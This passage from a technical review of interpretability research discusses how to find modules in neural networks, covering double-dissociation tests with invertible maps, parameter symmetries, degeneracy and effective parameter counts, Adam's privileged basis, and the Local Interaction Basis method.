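In one set of ten networks, each network received noisy motion and noisy colour at the same time, and a signal indicated which to report. Intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Removing the motion block lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour block lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The index is the weaker intended effect (31.4 points) minus the worse side effect (3.6 points), or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50%, so the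 index can be at most about 0.37, and 0.28 is three-quarters of that. Only general invertible maps reached this index, while reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every block size between 2 and 50 dimensions.

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, and others used tanh. They compared two tasks that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They measured specialisation by how much each neuron's activity varied in each task, and found that 74% of the softplus neurons specialised in one of the two, compared with 30% of the tanh neurons.

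Vision and language models had no single task accuracy to optimise, so the researchers trained T on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For images, the properties were content and style. They repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, and trained one block to place different versions of the same scene close together and the other to place different scenes in the same style close together. For sentences, the pairs were either paraphrases, which share meaning, or sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. To evaluate the result, they checked which property nearest neighbours shared in each block.

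| Allowed change of coordinates | Tanh networks, index | Softplus networks, index | Swin-Base, style and content ratios | GPT-2 XL, grammar and meaning advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 | 7.2, 2.6 | 0.85, 0.48 |
| Invertible map | 0.47 | 0.70 | 16.1, 5.3 | 0.95, 0.79 |

Swin-Base is a vision transformer. Its style ratio compares how often an image's neighbours share its style in the style block and in the content block, and its content ratio does the same for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The GPT-2 XL figures give the relative advantage of the right block over the wrong one at finding the matching sentence first, so 0 means no separation.

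In the tanh networks, separating the tasks by neurons failed, and even a learned reordering reached an index of only 0.08. Rotation and invertible maps both recovered a clear double dissociation. Someone who looked only at neurons would have wrongly concluded that these networks have no modules for the two tasks. The softplus networks were already separable by neurons, which fits Driscoll and colleagues' account.

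The exact figures deserve some caution. In the softplus networks, the invertible map scored slightly lower than the rotation, although every rotation is itself an invertible map, so the search does not always find the best solution. The researchers started the more flexible searches from simpler solutions, checked a rough version of the index during training and kept the best map. These choices favour maps that dissociate the tasks, and they partly build in the improvement from level to level. The final test used new trials, though, so these choices don't account for the gap between 0.00 and 0.37.

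### How much does a double dissociation prove?

Cognitive scientists argued about what double dissociations show long before anyone applied the test to transformers. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network that produced apparent double dissociations despite having a single mechanism. The effects of damage vary, so if researchers damage a network in enough ways, a few cases in the tails of the distribution will look selective by chance.

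*Commentary on Thomas* describes a different problem, using a network that David Plaut published in 1995. The network mapped written words to meanings through both feed-forward and recurrent connections. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections. Damaging the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, and damaging the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, even though the network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word.

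The motion-and-colour result is unlikely to be due to chance. For each of the ten networks, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps with the same stretching factors as the learned one, and none had an index as high as the learned map's. Plaut's objection is harder to dismiss. A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts of a network, but the tasks may still share many other parts. Removing the residual block from the motion-and-colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the residual contains something that both use.

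### Does the network use the subspaces?

The vision and language experiments are retrieval tests, although the study's abstract describes their results as dissociations under ablation. The tests show that a linear map can separate information about style and content into different blocks. None of the experiments involved removing the style block to see whether the model could still recognise objects, which Saha and colleagues name as the natural next step.

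Their own recurrent networks show why it matters, because a direction can predict a signal well even when the network doesn't depend on it. They also looked for the single directions that best predicted motion and colour. These explained 77% and 76% of the variance in the two signals, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Other checks make it more likely that the blocks capture something general. On images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, neighbours in the content block tended to match the shape. The style block better predicted human brain activity in early visual areas, and the content block in higher ones. In language, the grammar result is more impressive than the paraphrase result, because sentences that share a template have few words in common, while paraphrases often share many.

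The pattern was not universal. In five ResNets, an older family of convolutional image models, even invertible maps left both ratios below 1.3.

### Could a flexible map create the modules it finds?

A flexible enough change of coordinates can make almost any network appear to have almost any structure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested this for methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. With complex enough nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect even for networks that could not do the task. With linear maps, the match improved as the network's performance improved, and only the fully trained network came close to a perfect match.

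Saha and colleagues use linear maps only, which limits the danger. Invertible linear maps can still stretch faint directions until they dominate, so an appendix reports several controls:

- **Tasks that share computation.** In the 11-task networks, the researchers also tried to separate the stronger-stimulus task from a version with a memory delay, and from a version that requires ignoring some of the input. The best index over all the invertible maps they tried was 0.052 for softplus networks and 0.002 for tanh networks.
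- **Random and mistrained maps.** In the motion-and-colour networks, learned maps averaged 0.261. Random maps with matching stretching factors averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010.
- **Random labels.** After the researchers shuffled the content and style labels in the Swin-Base experiment, the ratios stayed close to 1 at every level.
- **Inseparable properties.** They tried to separate the exact content of an image of a digit from the digit's category. This cannot work, because the content determines the category. The method duly failed, although it separated content from style on the same images.

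Together, these controls make it implausible that the method can produce any specified separation. The first is the most persuasive because it uses trained networks, correct labels and ablation, and the method still failed where it should have.

The controls do not rule out that a map might find content and style in the activations of a network that never learned to process them separately, because both are real properties of the images and the data contained every combination of scene and style. Running the same procedure on untrained vision and language models would test this, but the appendix has no such control. Some of the invertible maps also had condition numbers around 10,000, so they could change which images count as neighbours in retrieval by stretching directions in which the activations barely vary. The separation held over a wide range of condition numbers, but the orthogonal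 maps are safer evidence because they cannot stretch any direction, and they already gave a style ratio of 7.2.

### More than two functions

Saha and colleagues separate only two functions at a time, which can work even when superposition prevents separating all of them. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, an invertible map can put any two features on separate axes with little distortion (a condition number of about 1.7). All three pairs would therefore pass a test for double dissociation, although no map can separate all three features at once. Separating every pair of functions does not show that a layer divides into a complete set of modules.

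Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole space at once, without choosing the functions in advance. They start from the observation that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "cat". Features that never occur together can overlap with little harm, but features that often occur together interfere if they overlap. So a layer might put each group of mutually exclusive features in superposition in its own subspace and keep the subspaces orthogonal to one another.

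One experiment used a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was present at a time. After training, features from the same group overlapped, while features from different groups were at right angles. In such a layer, no rotation gives each feature its own axis, but a rotation can separate the two groups. A layer can therefore have both superposition and modules, if the modules are groups of features.

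Huang and Hahn search for the groups without knowing the features. They look for a rotation that brings each data point close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. If a subspace contains one group, its points lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes parts of several groups, the points spread out. The method starts with many small subspaces and merges any two that still share too much information. In the toy network, it recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

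Huang and Hahn ran five tests in GPT-2 Small, based on circuits mapped in earlier research. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from an input that differed in a single piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured how concentrated the effect was in one subspace. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), their subspaces averaged 0.71. The best alternative averaged 0.56, and the stored coordinates of the residual stream averaged 0.21, the same as a random rotation.

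These scores measure whether a piece of information has a single location, which is a weaker property than working independently of the rest of the network. Replacing the contents of a subspace can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows that a subspace can have one part that varies with the information but does not affect later layers, and another that affects later layers but does not normally carry the information. Replacing both together changes the model's behaviour through a route it does not normally use. According to the paper, such subspaces are likely to exist in any MLP layer between two parts of a circuit that communicate through the residual stream.

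## Which changes to the weights should a modularity score ignore?

In the previous section, mixing the hidden layer of the two-chain network changed its weights and lowered its Q from 0.5 to 0, but left its output the same. If modularity is a property of the computation, the score should not have changed. This suggests that any modularity score should assign the same modules to two sets of weights that compute the same function.

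A modularity score should ignore changes to the weights that preserve the steps of the network's computation, but not every change that preserves its function. Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, just as one program might add numbers with a lookup table and another by carrying digits. One network may be modular and the other not, so their scores should be able to differ.

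### Changes that never affect the output

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same on every input. Four of these changes matter for a modularity score.

The simplest change to ignore is reordering the neurons in a layer. If we swap two neurons, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders. Reordering doesn't change n-cut or Q, because the nodes of a graph have no order. We can also reorder the attention heads in a layer without changing the output.

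For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and get the same output. This doesn't work for a tanh neuron, but we can flip the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Language models such as Llama use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two linear projections of the residual stream, only one of which passes through a nonlinear function. We can multiply the weights of the other projection by any nonzero number if we divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number.

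The third change happens inside attention heads. A head compresses each token's vector with a matrix W_V and writes the result back to the stream with a matrix W_O. Only the product W_O W_V affects the output. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows this in one line, for any invertible matrix S:

(W_O S)(S⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V

GPT-2's heads have 64 internal dimensions, so S has 4,096 entries, which we can choose almost freely. The head's internal coordinates therefore have no meaning on their own. The same is true for the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, but many newer models restrict this freedom with rotary position embeddings. These rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), the only rotations that still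 leave such a head unchanged are those that commute with the embedding. This leaves a 64-dimensional head with 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for a head without rotary embeddings.

Finally, we can rotate the whole residual stream, since it has no privileged basis. We multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R and each matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. We can't stretch the stream in the same way, because transformers normalise the vectors by their length before reading them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for idealised networks that allow any invertible change, that two exactly equivalent networks can have residual streams with no matching coordinates.

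The nonlinearity in the middle of an MLP rules out rotation, so the neurons there form a privileged basis. A ReLU still allows reordering and positive rescaling, because either change has the same effect before the ReLU as after it. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that two-layer ReLU networks have no other symmetries, except in the degenerate case where two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary. Outside that case, the function determines the neurons up to order and scale. Deeper ReLU networks can have additional hidden symmetries, which are more common in deep, narrow networks.

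*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) sorts symmetries into a hierarchy, from permutations to orthogonal maps to invertible maps. Saha and colleagues' subspace test uses the same three levels. Permutations (with rescaling) suit MLP neurons, orthogonal maps suit the residual stream, and general invertible maps suit the inside of an attention head.

### A neuron that switches modules

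Suppose a ReLU neuron reads from group A and writes to group B, both with weight 1. Within each group, the edges between the other neurons have a total weight of 5, and nothing else links the two groups. The neuron belongs equally to both groups, so putting it in either one gives an n-cut of 0.17 and a Q of 0.41.

If we rescale the neuron by 10, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the neuron's weights become 10 and 0.1. Putting the neuron in A cuts only the edge of 0.1 and gives an n-cut of 0.01. Putting it in B gives an n-cut of almost 1, so a weight-based method will put it in A. If we rescale by 0.1 instead, the weights are 0.1 and 10, and the same method will put the neuron in B.

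The rescaling also makes the whole network appear more modular by n-cut, which falls from 0.17 to 0.01 for the better partition, but less modular by Q, which falls from 0.41 to 0.37 for the same partition.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* deals with this problem in only one experiment, which added a training penalty that was lower for more clusterable weights. The network could reduce the penalty just by rescaling its neurons, which would not make it "more modular in any real sense". After each training step, the researchers therefore rescaled every hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a norm of √2, and rescaled its outgoing weights to compensate. The headline measurements on MLPs used the raw absolute weights. In convolutional networks, the researchers corrected for batch normalisation, a layer that standardises activations, but not for the rescaling of neurons in general. Comparing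 with shuffled copies doesn't remove the problem, since rescaling also changes the copies' scores by a different amount.

The √2 rule makes the answer consistent, but the answer depends on a convention. For the neuron above, the rule sets the incoming weight to 1.41 and the outgoing weight to 0.71, which puts the neuron in A. A rule that fixed the outgoing weights instead would put it in B.

It is unclear how much sensitivity to neuron rescaling distorts modularity scores on trained networks. Training with weight decay pulls each neuron towards the scale at which its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, because that scale minimises the penalty on squared weights. Training without weight decay does not have this effect.

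### Is the residual stream's basis really arbitrary?

The residual stream's coordinates often have special meaning in trained models, although they should have none because we can rotate the stream freely. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* using kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

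To find the cause, they replaced the normalisation layers with a version that works identically in every rotated basis, but the heavy tails remained. The trained model did not depend on its coordinates either, since rotating all of its weights barely changed the loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, using that weight's past gradients, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

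Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 when they trained the model with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but ran it in a different orthogonal basis, which brought the kurtosis close to 3 with no loss of performance. These results are good evidence that Adam is the main cause.

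The effect also appears in more recent open models. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), the inputs to the attention matrices of Llama-3.2-3B had an excess kurtosis of 24, which fell to about 0 after a rotation. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 140 before rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar tuning patterns recur along individual residual stream coordinates in independently trained language models. One explanation it offers is that some coordinates get most of their input from a few MLP neurons and inherit their tuning. The paper tests whether a coordinate carries more relevant information than a random direction, which is a much weaker property than encoding a single feature.

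Training can treat two equivalent networks differently. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had rotated coordinates inside their attention heads. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the whole parameter space, so the coordinates in which the weights are stored can help training.

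The stream's coordinates therefore reflect how training went, so a researcher may want to study them. But the finished network computes the same function in any rotated version, so a score of its modularity should not depend on them. Some published scores do depend on them. For example, the graphs in *Sparse but Not Simpler* include stream coordinates as nodes, and rotating the stream would change every edge.

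### Freedoms that depend on the data

All the changes so far leave the output the same on every input. Many others leave it the same only on the data the network receives. For example, if a ReLU neuron never fires on that data, we can change its outgoing weights freely. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which builds a common representation for the weights of different architectures, uses the term "accidental" for symmetries that hold only for particular weights, and does not try to find them.

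Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such freedoms hide a network's structure, because parameters that do nothing look the same as parameters that matter. They call this freedom degeneracy. To define it, they use the behavioural loss, which measures how far the outputs of a network with weights θ are from those of the original network with weights θ*:

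L_B(θ) = average over the training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

If the behavioural loss is zero, the changed network gives the same outputs as the trained network on every training input. Equal training loss doesn't guarantee this, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average error. The behavioural loss also has its minimum at the trained network's weights, even if training stopped early.

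They identify three sources of degeneracy and count the parameters that each frees in a fully connected network:

| Source | Condition on the training data | Parameters freed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent activations | A fixed weighted sum of a layer's activations is always zero | The width of the next layer, for each such sum |
| Dependent gradients | A fixed weighted sum of the output's gradients with respect to the next layer's inputs is always zero | Up to the width of the current layer, for each such sum |
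| Synchronised neurons | A block of s ReLU neurons fires on exactly the same inputs | s², of which s are ordinary rescalings |

When activations are dependent, different weights can have the same effect. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, a neuron in the next layer responds only to the sum of its weights from them, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) are equivalent. If the two neurons are in different groups, (1, 0) links the neuron in the next layer to one group and (0, 1) links it to the other. Each neuron in the next layer has its own such choice, so a layer of 100 neurons has 100 of them.

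Linearly dependent gradients also allow weight changes that have no effect. For example, if the output depends only on the difference between the inputs to two neurons in the next layer, adding the same amount to both inputs changes nothing. The weights from any neuron in the current layer to those two neurons can therefore change by the same amount without affecting the output. Counting these changes gives only an upper limit, because gradients describe small changes and a larger change may affect the output.

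Synchronised neurons can be mixed despite the nonlinearity. Take the two-chain network with ReLUs, and suppose its two inputs always have the same sign, so that both hidden neurons are on or both are off. We can feed the sum of the two inputs into hidden neuron 1 and subtract hidden neuron 2 from it at output 1. The sum has the same sign as each input, so each neuron is on for the same inputs as before, and the outputs stay the same. But the weight graph gains two edges between the chains, which raise its n-cut from 0 to 0.67 and lower its Q from 0.5 to 0.17. The network had the same scores earlier, when we added real connections between the chains.

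Attention has a similar freedom. If two heads in a layer always have the same attention pattern, their value and output matrices can be mixed without changing the layer's output. This adds 2d² free parameters, where d is the heads' internal dimension, or 8,192 for a pair of GPT-2's heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues also prove that removing some of these freedoms makes a network's connections sparser. In a fully connected ReLU network, for each free parameter due to dependent activations or synchronised neurons, one can choose coordinates in which at least one more pair of directions in adjacent layers does not interact. Removing these freedoms should therefore make any modules easier to find. But the proof assumes exact dependence, and they expect it to be only approximate in real networks, so any practical method needs a tolerance.

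### Counting the parameters that matter

The effective parameter count is the number of parameters left after subtracting the free ones. Since a parameter can be nearly free, Bushnaq and colleagues define the count from a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weights whose behavioural loss is below a cutoff ε. The effective parameter count is twice the rate at which log V grows with log ε:

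N_eff(ε) = 2 · d log V(ε) / d log ε

Suppose a network has two weights and a behavioural loss of w₁². The second weight doesn't affect the loss, and the loss is at most ε when the first weight is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^½, and the effective parameter count is twice the exponent, which is 1. In general, if N_free of a network's N parameters have no effect and each of the others adds a squared term to the loss, the effective count is N − N_free.

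The count can also be a fraction. A single weight with a loss of w⁴ has an effective count of one half, because the loss is so flat near zero that it only loosely constrains the weight. With a loss of 0.01w² + w⁴, the count is about one half when the cutoff ε is well above 0.0001, where the w⁴ term dominates, and one when ε is well below it, where the squared term dominates. How to choose the cutoff is an open problem. One suggestion is to base it on the variation between networks trained from different random starting points.

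Free directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the loss, can interfere with each other. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The effective number of free directions is therefore 1, not 2. From this, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks should tend to be more degenerate, because free directions in separate modules can't interfere with each other.

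They conjecture that a representation of the network with no redundancy would need exactly N_eff parameters. Removing their three sources of redundancy is only a start towards that representation, and they do not present the list as complete.

### What each method ignores

We compare the main ways of finding modules by whether they give the same modules before and after each change to the weights ("yes" means they do).

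| Method | Reordering neurons | Rescaling a neuron | Rotating the residual stream | Using the freedom from dependent activations | Mixing synchronised neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-cut on weights | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Correlation of activations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subspaces, rotations only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subspaces, any invertible map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
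| Integrated-gradient edges between neurons | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Rescaling multiplies a variable by a positive number, which doesn't change its correlation with anything. Weight changes that have no effect on the data don't change correlations either, because correlations are computed without the weights. Invertible maps work despite every change in the table, but Saha and colleagues limit how far a map may stretch the space, so their search could still fail after a very large rescaling.

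An integrated-gradient edge measures how much one node contributes to another. It multiplies the sending node's activation by the receiving node's sensitivity to it, averaged over the path from a baseline to the actual activation. If we scale up the neuron between groups A and B by 10, its activation becomes 10 times as large and B's sensitivity to it becomes 10 times smaller, so its edge to B stays the same. But its edge from A grows tenfold, because A now contributes to an activation that is 10 times as large. To ignore all these changes, a method must fix the coordinates and their scale before it computes any edges, which the interaction basis is meant to do.

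### The cost of ignoring too much

The number of yeses is a poor basis for choosing a method. Correlation has two of them because it leaves out the wiring. If most invoices in the training data contain both a date and an amount, the neurons for dates and amounts will be correlated even if no path connects them.

A flexible change of coordinates, even a linear one, can also create modules that a score then detects. Consider a linear network in which output 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ and output 2 is x₁ + 2x₂. If we use the sum and difference of the inputs and of the outputs as new coordinates, the output sum is three times the input sum and the output difference equals the input difference, so the network becomes two separate chains. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a version of their basis separates every linear network in this way. A modularity score computed in that basis therefore can't distinguish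 modular linear networks from non-modular ones. The separation isn't guaranteed for networks with nonlinearities, so a score can still distinguish those, but any layer that behaves almost linearly on the data will get some of its apparent modularity from the change of coordinates.

The neuron axes also matter to how an MLP computes, because its ReLUs act on individual neurons. Even if a rotation of the layer's activations separates two functions neatly, a single neuron may still help to produce both. A score that allows rotation in the middle of an MLP therefore measures whether later layers can read the two functions separately, not whether the network computed them separately.

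Ignoring weight changes that have no effect on a particular dataset carries a different risk, since those changes may matter on other data. If a researcher collects activations only from English text, the weights that handle French may appear to have no effect, and a score that ignores them will miss a French module. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay reduces this danger for inputs unlike anything in the training data, because it pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores unfamiliar directions. That argument applies only if the researcher's data covers what the network learned in training, which English text alone would not do for a network that also learned French.

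## How does an interaction basis turn a network into a graph?

A change of coordinates can reveal modules only if the network has them. Bushnaq and colleagues expected trained networks to have modules because modular networks should be more degenerate than others, and training seems to favour degenerate solutions. They also used this argument to get a rule for measuring the connections between modules, and they apply this rule in the interaction basis.

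### Why modular networks should have more freedom

If a network has three weights and its behavioural loss is w₁², the loss is zero whenever w₁ = 0, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃. The two free directions therefore don't interfere, and the zero-loss region is a plane. With the loss w₁²w₂² from the previous section, the free directions do interfere, and the zero-loss region is a cross, which has one dimension instead of two.

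Interference reduces the volume of low-loss weights. Suppose both weights in the second example lie between −1 and 1, and low loss means a loss below 0.0001. If the two directions didn't interfere, every setting would have low loss, and the area would be 4. With interference, the low-loss region is the cross with its arms thickened by the cutoff, and its area is about 0.22. Its effective parameter count is about 0.8 at this cutoff and approaches 1 as the cutoff shrinks.

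This kind of interference arises when one part of a network uses what another part computes. Suppose module A computes a variable v = ax that its own output doesn't use, and module B adds bv to its output. If a and b are both zero after training, the behavioural loss is proportional to a²b², so the zero-loss points again form a cross. We can change a freely only because B doesn't use v, and b only because A doesn't compute it. If no connection from A to B were possible, we could change a freely whatever happened in B.

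Bushnaq and colleagues generalise this by dividing a network's weights into those inside module A, those inside module B and those linking the two. If the linking weights are zero, changes inside A don't affect B, so the free directions of the two modules add up. With 30 free directions in A and 20 in B, the network has at least 50. If B reads some variables from A, only the free directions in A that leave all these variables unchanged are sure not to interfere with B. Each variable that B reads adds a constraint, so modules that exchange more variables should have less freedom in total.

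Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this argument holds the linking weights fixed. Changing those weights might open up further free directions, and nobody has worked out how many there would be or how they would interact with the rest. They therefore do not conclude that more modular networks reliably have fewer effective parameters. A task might also have far more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with a low loss. They say they know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an advantage in degeneracy, but this is weak support, since few people have looked for one.

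The claim that training favours degeneracy is also uncertain. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The theory measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient λ, which is half the effective parameter count in the limit of a vanishing cutoff. It describes Bayesian learning, which maintains a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), if two solutions a and b have comparable training loss, the log odds of b over a after n examples are about (λ_a − λ_b) log n.

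Suppose b has ten fewer effective parameters than a, so that λ_a − λ_b = 5. After a million examples, log n is 13.8 and the log odds are 69, so b is about 10³⁰ times as probable. But a would be about as probable as b if its average loss per example were just 0.00007 lower, because the effect of a difference in loss grows in proportion to n, while the effect of a difference in degeneracy grows only in proportion to log n. Degeneracy therefore determines which solution is more probable only when the solutions fit the data almost equally well. Real networks, however, learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights step by step. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

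There is better evidence that a trained network's weights can change a lot without much effect on its outputs, and that looking at individual neurons won't reveal this. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) ranked the directions in weight space by how strongly they affect a small network's outputs. They then rebuilt the trained weights from only the top-ranked directions and counted how many they needed to recover a given performance. The networks were "students" trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each neuron added to a student (21 parameters) raised the number of directions needed by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 once it was wider. Pruning methods, which remove individual weights or neurons, had to keep more and more parameters as the students grew. Matveev and colleagues infer that the redundant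 directions don't line up with weights or neurons. On MNIST, though, the number of directions needed grew roughly in proportion to the network's size, so extra width doesn't always produce redundancy. They did not study modularity.

### Why connections add up by logarithm

If modules are parts that constrain each other little, finding them requires measuring how much each connection constrains the parts it joins. Suppose part B receives a variable v from part A through a weight w. If moving along a direction that is free inside A changes v by Δv, the behavioural loss rises by about w² times the average of Δv². The loss stays below the cutoff ε only if the average of Δv² is below about ε/w².

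If w is 1, this holds v almost fixed. If w is as small as √ε, v can change by about 1, which we can treat as no constraint at all. For connections between these extremes, Bushnaq and colleagues write w = εᵏ, where k lies between 0 and ½. The condition becomes:

average of Δv² < ε^(1−2k)

A weak connection therefore imposes the same constraint as a strong one, but with a looser cutoff. Suppose that a connection with w = 1 shrinks the volume of low-loss weights by a factor proportional to ε^(γ/2). The effective parameter count is twice the exponent, so this connection adds γ effective parameters. With the looser cutoff, the factor is ε^((1−2k)γ/2), and the connection adds (1 − 2k)γ. Since k = log w / log ε, the number of effective parameters it adds is:

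γ · (1 − 2 log w / log ε) = γ · log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε)

If the cutoff ε is 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. A connection of 1 then adds γ parameters, a connection of 0.1 adds γ/2, and a connection of 0.01 adds none. Two connections of 0.1 therefore count as much as one connection of 1, although they sum to 0.2.

This can reverse the choice between two partitions. Suppose one partition cuts one edge of weight 1 and another cuts four edges of weight 0.1. The total weight cut, which n-cut uses, is 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the second scores better on n-cut if the groups have similar volumes. Under the logarithmic rule, the second partition's total is twice the first's. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest looking for the partition that minimises the sum of log(w/√ε) over the connections between modules.

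The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same amount of freedom at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the constraints to be independent only rarely, so they offer the rule as a starting guess. The result also depends on the cutoff ε. If ε is 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, a connection of 0.1 counts three-quarters as much as a connection of 1. The rule needs a fixed scale for v, so raw weights, which change when we rescale a neuron, can't serve as w.

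### How LIB chooses the coordinates

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) puts the theory into practice with a method called LIB. LIB gives each layer new coordinates, treats these as the layer's features, and makes them the nodes of a graph.

The method requires each layer to depend only on the layer before it. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the attention heads and MLPs, so the researchers include the stream in each layer's activations, and the layer passes it on. They also give each layer a coordinate that always equals 1, so that biases become ordinary weights. Normalisation layers divide every coordinate by a common quantity, which links every input to every output, so the researchers give that quantity its own node.

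For each layer, LIB takes the following steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset, record the layer's activations and subtract their average.
2. Find the principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and rotate the coordinates to line up with them.
3. Drop the directions in which the activations hardly vary, and divide each of the others by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and it gives every remaining direction a variance of 1.
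4. Compute the Jacobian for every input. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that tells how much each feature of the next layer changes when we change each direction of this one slightly.
5. Stack the Jacobians of all inputs into one tall matrix, find its right singular vectors and rotate the coordinates to line up with them. These are perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer's features across the dataset.
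6. Multiply each direction by its singular value, which measures that effect, and drop the directions whose effect is near zero.

If f is the layer's activation vector and f̂ is the vector of its LIB features, then f̂ = C f, where

C = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U H

The matrices act from right to left.

| Symbol | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| H | The average activations | Subtracts the average |
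| U | The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the activations | Rotates to the principal components |
| (D^½)⁺ | The variances along the principal components, in the diagonal matrix D | Divides by the standard deviations and drops directions with no variance |
| V | The right singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians | Rotates to the directions that matter to the next layer |
| Λ^½ | The singular values of the stacked Jacobians | Scales each direction by its effect on the next layer |

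The superscript plus marks a pseudoinverse. For a diagonal matrix like D^½, it inverts every nonzero entry and leaves the zeros as they are.

Whitening has to come before the second rotation, V. Whitened activations are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction, and any rotation preserves this. The method can therefore choose V to suit the next layer without reintroducing the correlations that the principal components removed.

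In the two-chain network with mixed hidden neurons, the hidden neurons hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the outputs are x₁ and x₂. Suppose a third hidden neuron holds x₃, which the outputs ignore, and the three variables are independent with mean zero and variances of 4, 1 and 9. The principal components of the hidden layer, in order of variance, are then x₃, x₁ and x₂, and whitening turns them into x₃/3, x₁/2 and x₂. The outputs have a derivative of 2 with respect to x₁/2, 1 with respect to x₂ and 0 with respect to x₃/3. Multiplying by these derivatives removes x₃ and restores x₁ and x₂, each of which connects to one output. LIB therefore recovers the two chains and discards x₃, which principal components alone would rank first.

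In this example, V changed nothing because the principal components were already the right directions. Suppose instead that the whitened coordinates are a and b, and that the next layer's features are 3(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each coordinate then affects both features, making four interactions. The right singular vectors lie along the diagonals a = b and a = −b, so V rotates the layer by 45 degrees and reduces the four interactions to two.

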